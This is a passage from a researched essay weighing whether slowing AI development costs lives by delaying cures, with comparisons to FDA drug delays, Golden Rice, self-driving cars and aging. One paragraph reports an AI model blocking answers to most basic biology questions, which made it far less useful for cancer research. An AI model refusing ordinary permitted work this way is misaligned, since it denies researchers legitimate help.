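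Optimists reply that AI can gather the missing data and change how trials work. Amodei says he means AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, and that the most common misunderstanding of his view is that AI would only analyse the data people give it. If AI also supplied better drug candidates and doubled the share that pass Phase 2, the same hospitals could test the same number of drugs and get about twice as many successes. And if a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, reliably predicted survival, researchers could measure it instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

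Javorsky agrees with much of this. She calls validating such biomarkers the most valuable technical problem in medicine and thinks they could shorten decade-long trials to years. She also wants trials that test several drugs at once and adapt as results come in, and she lists AI for redesigning trials among the tools that deserve funding now. She disagrees with Amodei mostly about whether any of this requires superintelligence.

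Transformer points out that AI could help validate the biomarkers that would speed up trials, but that the data for validating them have to come from trials at their present speed. This constraint need not be permanent, since each biomarker that researchers validate makes later trials faster. But the first round will be slow however capable the AI is, so starting to collect the data sooner would help whether or not anyone slows AI.

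### Whether AI takes money from medicine

Javorsky also argues that the race to superintelligence diverts money from medicine. The US National Cancer Institute had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2025, which is 1.3 per cent of the $540 billion that Javorsky expects private markets to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. She adds that biotechnology's share of funding is at a 20-year low. If AI is taking this money, slowing it could return some of it to medical research, and k would be lower than in the table, perhaps negative.

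Her figures do not establish that. A company that cancelled a data centre would probably not give the money to cancer researchers. Biotechnology's share of investment would also fall if investors put as much into it as before and far more into AI. She told the Center for Humane Technology that venture funding for new biotech ideas is at a 10-year low, which is more relevant, but AI is only one possible cause. Lazarus (2026), in *AI drug discovery leaders warn U.S. health funding cuts risk falling behind*, reported that the U.S. government had pulled tens of billions of dollars from national health funding.

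AI also attracts money to medicine. Investors and companies put more than $70 billion into bringing AI into the life sciences between 2020 and 2024, according to Transformer. In September 2026, Enveda raised $311 million to use AI to search plants and microbes for drugs (Wu, 2026, *Enveda, an AI drugmaker, banks $311M in venture funding*). The net effect on medical research could be positive or negative.

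### What AI has delivered by late 2026

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. One earlier candidate got no further than Phase 1, and another failed in Phase 2a, an early test of whether a drug works. Enveda has three candidates in human trials, for immune diseases and obesity.

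There is no agreed standard for how much AI a drug's discovery must involve for the drug to be called "AI-discovered". Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Some enthusiasts have also credited AI with discovering Moderna's cancer vaccine. The publication Transformer calls that a huge stretch because, although the developers used machine learning, they had worked on the vaccine for years before ChatGPT appeared.

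The lack of approvals is only weak evidence about current models. A drug that finishes Phase 3 in 2026 entered trials years earlier, and its designers used the tools they had then. Because trials take years, a drug that a 2026 model designs from scratch is unlikely to reach many patients before about 2030. Zasocitinib treats psoriasis, which rarely kills, so its approval would be good evidence that these methods can produce a working drug but would hardly change the death rate. Amodei conceded in 2026 that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises.

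AI has a stronger record in finding disease, where good data already exist. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI software contributed to a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Demsas notes that nearly all patients survive five years if doctors find breast cancer before it spreads, compared with about a third if it has spread to other parts of the body. That gap exaggerates the benefit of early detection, because a patient diagnosed earlier lives longer after the diagnosis even if her death is not delayed. But if AI detects dangerous tumours while they are treatable, it will prevent some deaths without any new drug.

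### When a slowdown would cost fewer lives

The software in MASAI is a specialised tool, and a pause in training general-purpose models would not affect it. Javorsky says that small companies and universities, rather than the large AI companies, are building the programs that predict whether a new compound is toxic or help surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumour. Such programs don't match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so they would fall outside even the wide definition of superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill. Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* is about the treatments that caution delays. One reader replied that curing cancer does not require AI with general human-level abilities, so nobody has to choose between racing to build such AI and stopping all AI.

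General-purpose models matter to medicine too. Pierson's doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data and now describe what they want in plain English. But a slowdown would not take those models away, and she thinks researchers have not yet made full use of them. The more existing AI can still contribute, the higher c is and the lower k is.

Medical progress during a slowdown would also reduce the deaths from further delay. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. A government that slowed general-purpose AI while supporting medical AI could therefore reduce the deaths that its own policy causes.

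A slowdown might bring cures forward if it prevented an accident that would halt AI for a decade. A one-year slowdown would, on average, save as much time as it took if it lowered the probability of such an accident by ten percentage points. For a three-month slowdown, two and a half points would be enough. We can only guess whether any real slowdown would lower the risk that much, but safety problems have already interrupted medical uses of AI on a small scale. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, it blocked answers to most basic questions about biology because it feared that people might use the model to develop biological weapons. Pierson writes that this made the model far less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Within days the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down.

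Competition can also draw researchers away from medicine. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer, done more work like AlphaFold and "maybe cured cancer", but that ChatGPT had forced him into a commercial race. Dubach repeats the remark in *Do Not Disturb My Circles* and estimates that training the second version of AlphaFold cost less than a million dollars. If Hassabis is right, a less hurried industry might have produced more medical advances. But he is speculating about what he would have done, and the race also paid for the general-purpose models that scientists now use.

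### When a slowdown would cost more

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. Several would delay medicine further. Badly written rules could add paperwork for useful applications without addressing the real dangers. A pause could cause a recession, which would leave less money for research and hospitals. A pause that governments present as brief could become a permanent ban.

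Other items on Bostrom's list would make AI more dangerous when it arrived. Development might move to secret programmes, to less careful countries or to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving while nobody trained larger models, capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ended, leaving society little time to adapt. Meanwhile, people would remain exposed to threats that more advanced AI might have helped to prevent, such as engineered diseases. Bostrom also mentions possible benefits, including more money for safety research. He does not assign probabilities to any of the 14 items.

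AI development might be difficult to restart after a pause, even if everyone wanted to. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, November 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that recent progress depends on a self-reinforcing wave of investment. If a pause interrupted it, investors would leave, and AI would advance only as fast as computer chips improve. The writer concludes that a pause would probably become an "AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress.

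Even a small chance that a pause leads to a much longer delay can greatly increase the expected number of deaths. If a one-year pause has a 90 per cent chance of ending on time and a 10 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, the expected delay is 2.9 years, and the expected deaths nearly triple. The risk of a long delay is probably lower for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that applies to one model at a time, because companies keep working and investors can see when it will end. The risk is greatest for a ban with no end date, which would lead to the most deaths even without this risk if AI turned out to be as useful to medicine as Amodei expects.

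## Earlier accusations that delay kills: drugs, Golden Rice and self-driving cars

Long before Andreessen's manifesto, critics accused drug regulators of killing people by delaying new drugs. Others have said the same of campaigners against genetically modified rice and of people who distrust self-driving cars. These accusations follow the same steps as his, but researchers could eventually check some of those steps: whether the product worked, how many lives it saved and what had held it up.

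### Drugs and the invisible graveyard

The economist Alex Tabarrok uses the phrase "invisible graveyard" for the people who die because the FDA has not yet approved a drug that would have saved them. In *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021), written while Americans were waiting for home tests for COVID-19, he called it "the place they buried people killed by FDA delay". Decades earlier, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, had also blamed FDA delay for deaths. Its *Deadly Overcaution* said reporters should ask, whenever the FDA announced a life-saving drug, how many people had died while the agency was deciding.

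Much of the dispute goes back to a 1962 law. Companies already had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and Congress now required them to show that it worked. Within five years, the average review had grown from seven months to thirty. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that fewer than half as many new drugs had appeared after the law as earlier trends predicted. He also tested whether the law had kept useless drugs off the market. If it had, doctors should have kept prescribing drugs introduced after it for longer, but sales of those drugs held up no better than sales of older ones. Peltzman concluded that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

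Peltzman did not count deaths, and the fall in new drugs could have had other causes, such as chemists having already made the easy discoveries. A comparison with Britain partly answers that objection, because British companies drew on the same science. According to CEI, 114 of the 204 new drugs that reached Americans between 1977 and 1987 had already been on sale in Britain, for more than five years on average. Only 41 of Britain's 186 new drugs had reached Americans first, by an average of two and a half years. The two countries withdrew similar numbers of drugs as unsafe, so the longer wait doesn't seem to have protected Americans much.

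The best-known death toll attributed to delay is for beta-blockers, which slow the heart and make a second, fatal heart attack less likely. From 1967 the FDA held several back for about ten years, largely because it suspected that they caused tumours. William Wardell, a scholar of drug regulation, estimated that one of them, practolol, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. When the FDA approved a beta-blocker for heart attack survivors in 1981, it said the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, concluded that as many as 100,000 people had died waiting for the drugs.

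Reaching 100,000 deaths requires multiplying the FDA's highest annual figure by about six years and assuming that every suitable patient would have taken the drug throughout. American doctors could already prescribe an older beta-blocker, propranolol, which the FDA had approved for other heart conditions. The Norwegian trial that did most to show that beta-blockers keep heart attack survivors alive was not published until 1981. Practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Donald Kennedy, who ran the FDA in the late 1970s, defended the animal tests by arguing that many people would take beta-blockers for years. The delay probably did cost lives, perhaps thousands, but 100,000 is best read as an upper bound.

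Some of the waiting is also unavoidable. CEI objects to the nine and a half months the FDA spent reviewing misoprostol, which prevents the stomach ulcers that some painkillers cause. Those ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year. But somebody had to check the evidence that misoprostol worked, and CEI accepts that companies would run many of their trials even without the FDA. The fair comparison is between the FDA's review and the fastest one that would still have caught a bad drug.

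### Weighing faster reviews against unsafe drugs

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let economists study the effects of faster drug reviews. Under the act and its renewals, drug companies pay fees and the FDA commits to deciding on most applications within six to ten months. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated from drug sales that the faster reviews had brought a gain equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that drugs the FDA approved and later withdrew as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. They called this an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the act and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

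They calculated the life-years gained from a dollar value, rather than by counting patients who lived longer. They valued the combined benefit to patients and drug companies at $14 to $31 billion, then divided it by $100,000 per year of life. Patients received only $7 to $20 billion of that benefit, or 70,000 to 200,000 life-years at the same rate.

The estimated loss may be far too low. It relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies had reported to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. By that count, Vioxx, a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004, killed 1,349 people. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues instead compared patients of a large Californian health provider who took Vioxx with others who took similar painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks across the United States, 44 per cent of them fatal,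 or 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. If each person who died lost 16 years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assumed, Vioxx alone took at least 600,000 life-years, about twice their highest estimate of the gain.

That doesn't prove that the faster reviews did more harm than good, because a slower review might have approved Vioxx too. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, rejected Graham's figures because they came from a mathematical model. "These are not real deaths," she said. The deaths in the invisible graveyard, including those attributed to the beta-blocker delay, also come from models, so it is inconsistent to count them and dismiss Graham's, or the reverse.

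### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is the standard example of a delay that protected people. A German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and it eventually went on sale in more than 40 countries. When its American distributor sought FDA approval in 1960, the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld it while she looked into reports of nerve damage. The following year, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it. Because Kelsey had waited, the United States had very few such cases.

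She was not looking for birth defects. Her delay helped because it gave an unsuspected danger time to appear elsewhere, a benefit nobody could have calculated beforehand. Anyone estimating the harm done by her caution in 1960 would have counted only the patients missing out on a good sedative.

Critics of the FDA can fairly reply that Kelsey stopped thalidomide using the agency's existing powers to check safety, whereas the law Congress passed in response in 1962 required proof that drugs work. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, call that law the bigger tragedy because it led companies to develop fewer useful drugs over the next six decades. They may be right, but it is much harder to count deaths from the lack of a drug that nobody developed than deaths from the lack of one that British patients were already taking.

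### Why regulators fear one mistake more than the other

A regulator can kill people by approving a harmful drug or by holding back a good one. Tabarrok argues, in a passage that AEI quotes, that the FDA has more to lose from approving a harmful drug, because newspapers can identify at least some of the victims. Patients who die for lack of an unapproved drug rarely know that it exists. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* points out that if they do ask, the agency can answer that it is still resolving safety questions, and nobody is in a position to contradict it. Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, could not find any case in the agency's history in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, although hearings to criticise approvals had been too frequent to count.

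AIDS was an exception, because the patients knew about the drugs and organised. They protested at the FDA's headquarters in October 1988, and the agency made experimental drugs somewhat easier to get. It had already reviewed AZT, the first AIDS drug, in a record 107 days. (Other terminally ill patients later sued for access to experimental drugs, in the Abigail Alliance case.)

The economist Casey Mulligan has pointed out another way delay can cause harm. As Tabarrok explains in *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), people who cannot get a vaccine turn to substitutes, such as closing schools or cancelling medical appointments, which nobody has to prove safe or effective to the FDA. A count of the people the vaccine would have saved leaves out any harm the substitutes do.

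All this is good evidence that drug regulators lean towards delay. It doesn't carry over easily to AI, where companies mostly decide for themselves what to train and when to release it. They earn money by moving quickly and may lose customers to a rival if they wait. So an accelerationist who borrows the idea of the invisible graveyard still has to show that AI developers are too cautious.

### Golden Rice

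Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Children who get too little vitamin A can go blind and are more likely to die from infections. In June 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to end its campaign against the crop. Their open letter, Support Precision Agriculture's *Laureates Letter Supporting Precision Agriculture (GMOs)* (2016), attributes one to two million preventable deaths a year to vitamin A deficiency. It ends with the question of how many poor people must die "before we consider this a 'crime against humanity'". In 2023 the Nobel laureate Richard Roberts told an audience in Germany that Greenpeace was "literally killing people" and that the rice could prevent the deaths of two million children a year, according to Times Higher Education's *Nobelist* (2023).

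Both numbers are raw counts, like the 62 million annual deaths in the argument about AI, not estimates of Greenpeace's effect. Both also look too high. Two million would be about two-fifths of all yearly deaths of children under five, and Gretchen Stevens and colleagues estimated in 2015 that vitamin A deficiency had killed about 106,000 children in 2013.

In 2014, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. At 70 years per child, that would be 20,000 deaths, or about 2,000 a year. They also calculated that, given the health benefits, the government was acting as if the crop carried hidden costs of at least $199 million a year when it withheld approval. They took that sum as a sign of how powerful the crop's opponents were. The whole calculation assumes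 that India could have had Golden Rice since the early 2000s.

Greenpeace told the Nobel laureates that it was not to blame, because Golden Rice had "failed as a solution", according to EcoWatch's *Greenpeace to Nobel Laureates*. It told Sustainable Brands that the rice was not yet a viable product. The Ecologist's *Pro-GMO campaign exploits Nobel laureates in 'Golden Rice' Greenpeace attack* accused the laureates' side of pretending that the crop was ready to plant.

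Greenpeace had an interest in that answer, but Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, two academics who had studied rice farming in the Philippines, reached a similar conclusion in 2016. The first Golden Rice, announced in 2000, contained very little beta-carotene. A version with up to 23 times as much followed in 2005, and breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that Asian farmers grow. In Philippine trials, the modified plants yielded less than ordinary rice. Activists wrecked a trial plot in 2013, but Stone and Glover found little evidence that protests explained the delay, and at the time nobody had asked the Philippine regulator for permission to sell the crop. Supporters of Golden Rice can reply that campaigners had also pushed for strict rules on field trials, which slowed the breeders down. That is plausible, but it would make the campaigners only one of several causes.

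In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for farmers. In April 2024, at the request of a farmers' network, Greenpeace and others, its Court of Appeals revoked the permit and ordered growing to stop until government agencies had shown that the crop was safe. This made the accusation stronger, because opponents had now directly stopped farmers from planting an approved crop. The number of deaths is still uncertain, partly because vitamin A capsules and fortified foods already reach many of the same children.

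### Self-driving cars

In October 2016 Elon Musk complained that journalists focused on the few crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and said little about the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year. He warned reporters that if a negative article puts people off autonomous vehicles, "you're killing people", according to AP's *Tesla CEO*.

Musk's evidence was that Teslas had covered 222 million miles on Autopilot with one confirmed driver death. The average American rate would have produced about 2.4 deaths over that distance. But even if Autopilot were as dangerous as ordinary driving, it would have had one death or none about three times in ten by chance. Autopilot also worked mainly on highways, where fatal crashes are rarer per mile, and a human was supposed to be watching. Raj Rajkumar, who led research on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University,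 called the claim premature. Tesla was already selling a "full self-driving" option, but buyers could not yet let the car drive itself.

A year later the research organisation RAND put numbers on the cost of waiting. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents the results of *The Enemy of Good*, a report in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled American road deaths under 500 sets of assumptions. Two of their scenarios show the method:

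| | Sell the cars early | Wait until they are nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | About 90% better |
| Time until they cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, and selling early saved at least as many lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios. The main reason is that the model's cars improve by driving. Those on sale from 2020 are 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the cautious policy puts any cars on the road. Kalra's husband was president of the self-driving start-up Nuro, though RAND says that this did not influence the report. She did not recommend selling the cars as soon as they were safer than the average driver, because she warned that a bad crash could cause a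 backlash that stopped the whole industry and led to the most deaths of all.

Something like that has happened to individual companies. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger note in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down the driverless programmes of Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise, whose car dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023. The model's central choice never arose either, because nobody had a driverless car ready to sell to the public in 2020. Waymo, which now leads, improved its cars in its own fleet without first selling millions of them.

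Waymo's record is the best evidence in any of the three cases. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) examined 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It found significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with serious injuries and with airbag deployments than human drivers would have had in the same places, including 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. By June 2026 the fleet had covered 271 million driverless miles, and Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

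Those numbers come from the company, but Teoh and colleagues, who work on road safety for American insurers, independently reached a similar result. They read the reports of hundreds of incidents and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. The injury crash rate was lower partly because nearly half the Waymos in these crashes were empty. The comparison also leaves out freeways and other companies' cars.

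Nobody has yet shown that Waymo prevents deaths, though it very probably does. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied were in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so the absence of any Waymo fatal crashes over 50 million miles proves little. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six in 271 million miles. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

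Even so, the accusation is much better supported than it was in 2016. John Stossel writes in Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026) that politicians who slow the arrival of these cars have "blood on their hands". He was arguing with Luis Sepulveda, a New York state senator who wants every vehicle for hire to have a human driver. Sepulveda doubts that humans drive worse than machines, but his main concern is the more than 100,000 people who he thinks would lose their jobs. The cause of the delay is hardly in dispute. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the company's absence from the city to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions, while its cars were operating in ten other American cities.

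Stossel also uses a raw count, the 100 Americans who die in car crashes every day, but a ban on robotaxis in one city affects few of them. In a hypothetical city with 250 road deaths a year, robotaxis that replaced a tenth of all driving and prevented 80 per cent of the deaths in that tenth would save 20 lives a year. Losing 20 lives a year to protect jobs is still serious, particularly if the city could compensate the drivers instead. Sepulveda suggested something similar when he said that Waymo should pay for the disruption.

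Other cities have complaints that crash statistics may miss. *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) reports that driverless taxis had obstructed emergency crews. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut. If a stalled robotaxi holds up an ambulance and the patient dies, the death will not appear in Waymo's crash rate. A city that asks for better access for ambulances also slows robotaxis down a little, but it does so to save lives. A Minneapolis proposal described in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) would put a paid human monitor in every car, which would make rides more expensive without banning them.

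### How frontier AI compares

The accusation was strongest where the product existed, someone had measured its effect, and critics could name the cause of the delay.

| Case | Did the product exist? | Had anyone measured its benefit? | What held it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-blockers, 1970s | Yes, in Britain | In part | FDA testing rules |
| Golden Rice, 2016 | Only in trials | Not its effect on deaths | Mainly breeding problems, according to Stone and Glover |
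| Golden Rice, after the 2024 ruling | Yes | Not its effect on deaths | A court order |
| Self-driving cars, 2016 | No | No | Engineering |
| Waymo in New York, 2026 | Yes | Yes for injuries, not yet for deaths | City and state politics |
| AI that cures major diseases, 2026 | No | No | So far, mainly research |

Of these cases, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, most resembles the self-driving cars of 2016. Most proposals for a slowdown would leave today's models in use and postpone their successors. No country yet has AI that would cure major diseases, so nobody can compare patients with and without it, as Wardell could with beta-blockers. The best measured benefit of AI in medicine so far, in the Swedish breast-screening trial, came from a specialised tool rather than a frontier model.

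The accusation would be stronger for AI in one respect. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill and American companies stopped training larger models, the bill would clearly be the reason they stopped. But slow trials or missing data might still delay a cure more than the ban did, just as poor yields caused much of Golden Rice's delay.

The harm from moving too fast may also be harder to undo with AI. Merck could take Vioxx off the market, and Cruise could take its cars off the road. Supporters of a slowdown fear that nobody could withdraw a superintelligence. If they are right, the usual method of approving a product, watching for harm and correcting mistakes would not work.

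An accelerationist can fairly object that these tests depend on hindsight. In 2016 nobody had shown that driverless cars prevent injuries, but ten years later Waymo's do. If a death from delay counts only after someone has measured the benefit, the people who die in the meantime never count. That is a good reason to include expected deaths in any decision about slowing AI, and so to accept the cost claim, but it is weak support for accusing the doubters of killing. Musk's forecast came true years later, and for another company's cars. The reporters he accused in 2016 were right that Autopilot could not safely drive by itself at the time. An Ohio man had died using it that May, when neither he nor the car braked for a truck crossing the highway.

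## Whether deaths from aging count as preventable

The largest death tolls that critics attribute to an AI slowdown depend on counting deaths from the diseases of old age. According to *Partial cellular reprogramming*, a review of research on rejuvenating cells, cardiovascular disease, cancer, respiratory disease and diabetes cause more than two-thirds of all deaths worldwide. With 62 million deaths a year, that is more than 41 million. Excluding these deaths would leave any estimate far below Barnett's 680 million deaths from a ten-year pause.

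Many people who die of these diseases are not old. WHO's *SDG Target 3.4* puts deaths from noncommunicable diseases at 43 million in 2021, about 18 million of them among people under 70. The other 25 million were about 44 per cent of all deaths that year, excluding pandemic-related deaths. So the age-related share of deaths is more than two-thirds if it includes everyone who dies of these diseases, but less than half if it includes only those aged 70 or older.

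Researchers also draw up different lists of age-related diseases. *Measuring population ageing* (Chang, Skirbekk and colleagues, 2019) included a disease if the rate of new cases among adults rises more and more steeply with age. The resulting 92 diseases caused 51 per cent of the disability and lost years of life among adults in 2017. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm to group diseases by the ages at which they do most harm. Drowning and ovarian cancer are on the first list but not the second. The group is large by either method, and Ashwin and colleagues found that even in the poorest countries it will take slightly more healthy years from a newborn than any other group.

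### Three meanings of "preventable"

A death is preventable now if an existing treatment or public health measure would have averted it, as when an unvaccinated child dies of measles. It is preventable by research if no remedy exists yet but researchers could produce one before the patient dies. It is preventable in principle if no law of nature rules out a remedy, however long it might take to find.

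Government statisticians use "avoidable" to mean something close to "preventable now". The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calls a death avoidable if the person was under 75 and good public health measures or timely medical care could have averted it. It counted more than 3 million such deaths in 36 countries in 2023. Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, uses the same age limit and counted about a million avoidable deaths in the EU that year. Medical care could have averted 376,000 of them, and better public health measures could have averted the other 655,000, including 136,000 from lung cancer. Latvia's rate was more than three times that of Cyprus, although both countries have access to the same medical science.

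The age limit leaves out most of the deaths that matter to the argument about AI. If a cheap drug would have prevented a fatal heart attack, the death counts as avoidable at 74 but not at 76. The statistics can also overcount, because they are based on a list of causes and not on each patient's case. The Office for National Statistics' *Avoidable mortality in the UK QMI* (2025) warns that doctors could not have averted every death from a listed condition, since some patients already have advanced disease when they are diagnosed.

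These figures do little to support the accelerationist argument. People die of avoidable causes because they smoke, drink, or don't get care that already exists, and slowing AI would not take any of that care away. AI might help health services reach more patients, but so would money and better policy.

Andreessen wrote of deaths that were "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing", so his accusation depends on deaths being preventable by research. Whether research can prevent a death depends on when the death happens. No research that began when doctors first described AIDS in 1981 could have saved a man who died of it in 1983, but a man who died in 1995 might have lived if researchers had found the drug combinations that came into use in 1996 a year earlier. HIV is now on the official list of avoidable causes of death, which the Office for National Statistics says needs revising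 as medicine advances.

Similarly, a slowdown that starts today does not kill anyone who dies this week, because no AI project would have produced a cure by then. The current figure of 170,000 deaths a day is a stand-in for the number of people who will be dying each day when a cure could arrive.

"Preventable in principle" is too broad to support any accusation. Antibiotics cure plague, and no law of nature prevented anyone from making them in 1348, so every Black Death death was preventable in principle. Yet nobody blames medieval rulers for not funding the research needed to develop antibiotics.

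### The dispute over "old age" as a diagnosis

Some campaigners hoped to settle part of this question by getting aging into the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which health services worldwide use to record illnesses and causes of death. For ICD-11, which took effect in January 2022, WHO planned to replace the old entry for "senility" with one for "old age". WHO listed the entry under symptoms and signs, so it was not calling aging a disease. But a second new code, for "ageing-related" conditions, described the processes behind them as "pathological". *Debate Rages on the Inclusion of Old Age in the ICD-11*, on the longevity news site Lifespan.io, credits both codes to the work of Daria Khaltourina of the International Longevity Alliance. Her allies hoped that official recognition would encourage people to develop treatments for aging itself.

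Doctors and advocates for older people objected to including "old age" as a diagnosis in ICD-11. Rabheru, Byles and Kalache (2022), in *How "old age" was withdrawn as a diagnosis from ICD-11*, describe the campaign they took part in, including a Brazilian movement with the slogan "Old Age is Not a Disease". Campaigners feared that a doctor who could write "old age" on a form would stop looking for something to treat. The Latin American Academy of Medicine for Older Persons argued in *Old age and the new ICD-11* that old age is not a health problem for many people who reach it. After meeting the campaigners in October 2021, WHO renamed the entry "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity" and changed "pathological" to "biological".

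Longevity advocates disagreed about whether the new name was a defeat. The biologist David Sinclair lamented it, but the International Longevity Alliance's *Aging is a medical target in ICD-11 with 2 codes* described it as a better basis for designing treatments with measurable effects. The French medical index CISMeF still lists "ageing", "senile decay" and "advanced age" as synonyms for the entry.

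The code may affect insurance and research funding, but it has little to do with whether these deaths are preventable. Drowning is not a disease, but people can prevent it. WHO describes aging as a build-up of molecular and cellular damage that raises the risk of disease and eventually leads to death. If a treatment repaired that damage, people would live longer however their condition was classified, and the classification would not bring the treatment closer.

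### The case for counting these deaths in full

Bostrom (2005), in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, argued that people have grown so used to death from aging that they no longer see it as a catastrophe. In his story, a dragon demands ten thousand people every evening, and more as the population grows. The authorities mostly send older people, who are as healthy as the young but have already had a few decades of life. For centuries nothing can pierce the dragon's scales, so wise men teach everyone to accept the dragon. When engineers see how to build a missile that would kill it, the king's advisers hesitate. After the dragon dies, the king laments that they could have killed it years earlier and saved millions of people.

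The moral of Bostrom's fable is that we have the same compelling reasons to fight aging as the people had to kill the dragon. He conceded that resignation made sense while nobody could do anything about aging, and that medicine still had no acceptable way to slow it. But he thought scientists could now see where to look for one, and he called the search "an urgent, screaming moral imperative". If the cure came a year late, he wrote, more people than the population of Canada would die, at about 70 a minute.

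Seventy deaths a minute is 37 million a year, a figure that assumes the cure would work and prevent every death from aging. Fight Aging!'s *The Fable Of The Dragon-Tyrant*, a longevity advocate's post recommending the story, puts the annual figure at fifty million deaths "that might have been prevented". Both are raw counts, like the 62 million.

"The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" is persuasive about complacency but a poor guide to AI, because nobody in the kingdom has reason to fear that the missile will kill everyone. One of the test missiles goes astray and kills hundreds of people in a hospital, and the tests continue. Someone who supports slowing AI could agree with Bostrom about aging and still want more tests before advanced AI is released.

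Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher who wants to repair the damage of aging piece by piece, accused fellow scientists of costing lives. He used a figure of roughly 100,000 deaths from aging a day. He saw no moral difference between saving a life and extending one, since a doctor who saves a patient only postpones that patient's death. The title of his 2005 article in *EMBO Reports* stated that resistance to debate about postponing aging was "delaying progress and costing lives". Twenty-eight researchers replied in the same journal that his programme was too implausible to command any respect among informed scientists.

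If the critics of de Grey's programme were right, their resistance caused no deaths, because the programme would have saved no one. Doctors still cannot reverse aging, but that doesn't prove de Grey wrong, since few people funded the research he wanted. The same uncertainty applies whenever someone is accused of delaying a remedy that has never existed.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1970 essay "Death" gives the usual explanation of why death is bad at any age, which is that it takes away the good life the person would otherwise have had. Epicurus had argued that death cannot harm us, because when it comes we no longer exist. Nagel answered that a person can suffer a loss without experiencing it. For example, if an injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented baby, he has lost a great deal, though he doesn't mind.

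Nagel saw that old age was a hard case for this view. People think it tragic that Keats died in his twenties, but not that Tolstoy died at 82. If nobody lives to 150, it seems odd to call missing those years a misfortune, but Nagel was inclined to call it one. He pointed out that if we were all bound to die after six months of agony, being inevitable would not make the agony any less bad.

Nagel argues that how bad a death is depends on what would have happened otherwise. On this view, a man of 85 who would have had another year of severe dementia loses little by dying, but if a rejuvenation treatment had been a month away, he loses perhaps centuries of life. Forecasts about AI therefore affect estimates of both how many deaths a slowdown adds and how bad each one is, so an accelerationist who is too optimistic about the technology overestimates both.

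### Natural lifespans

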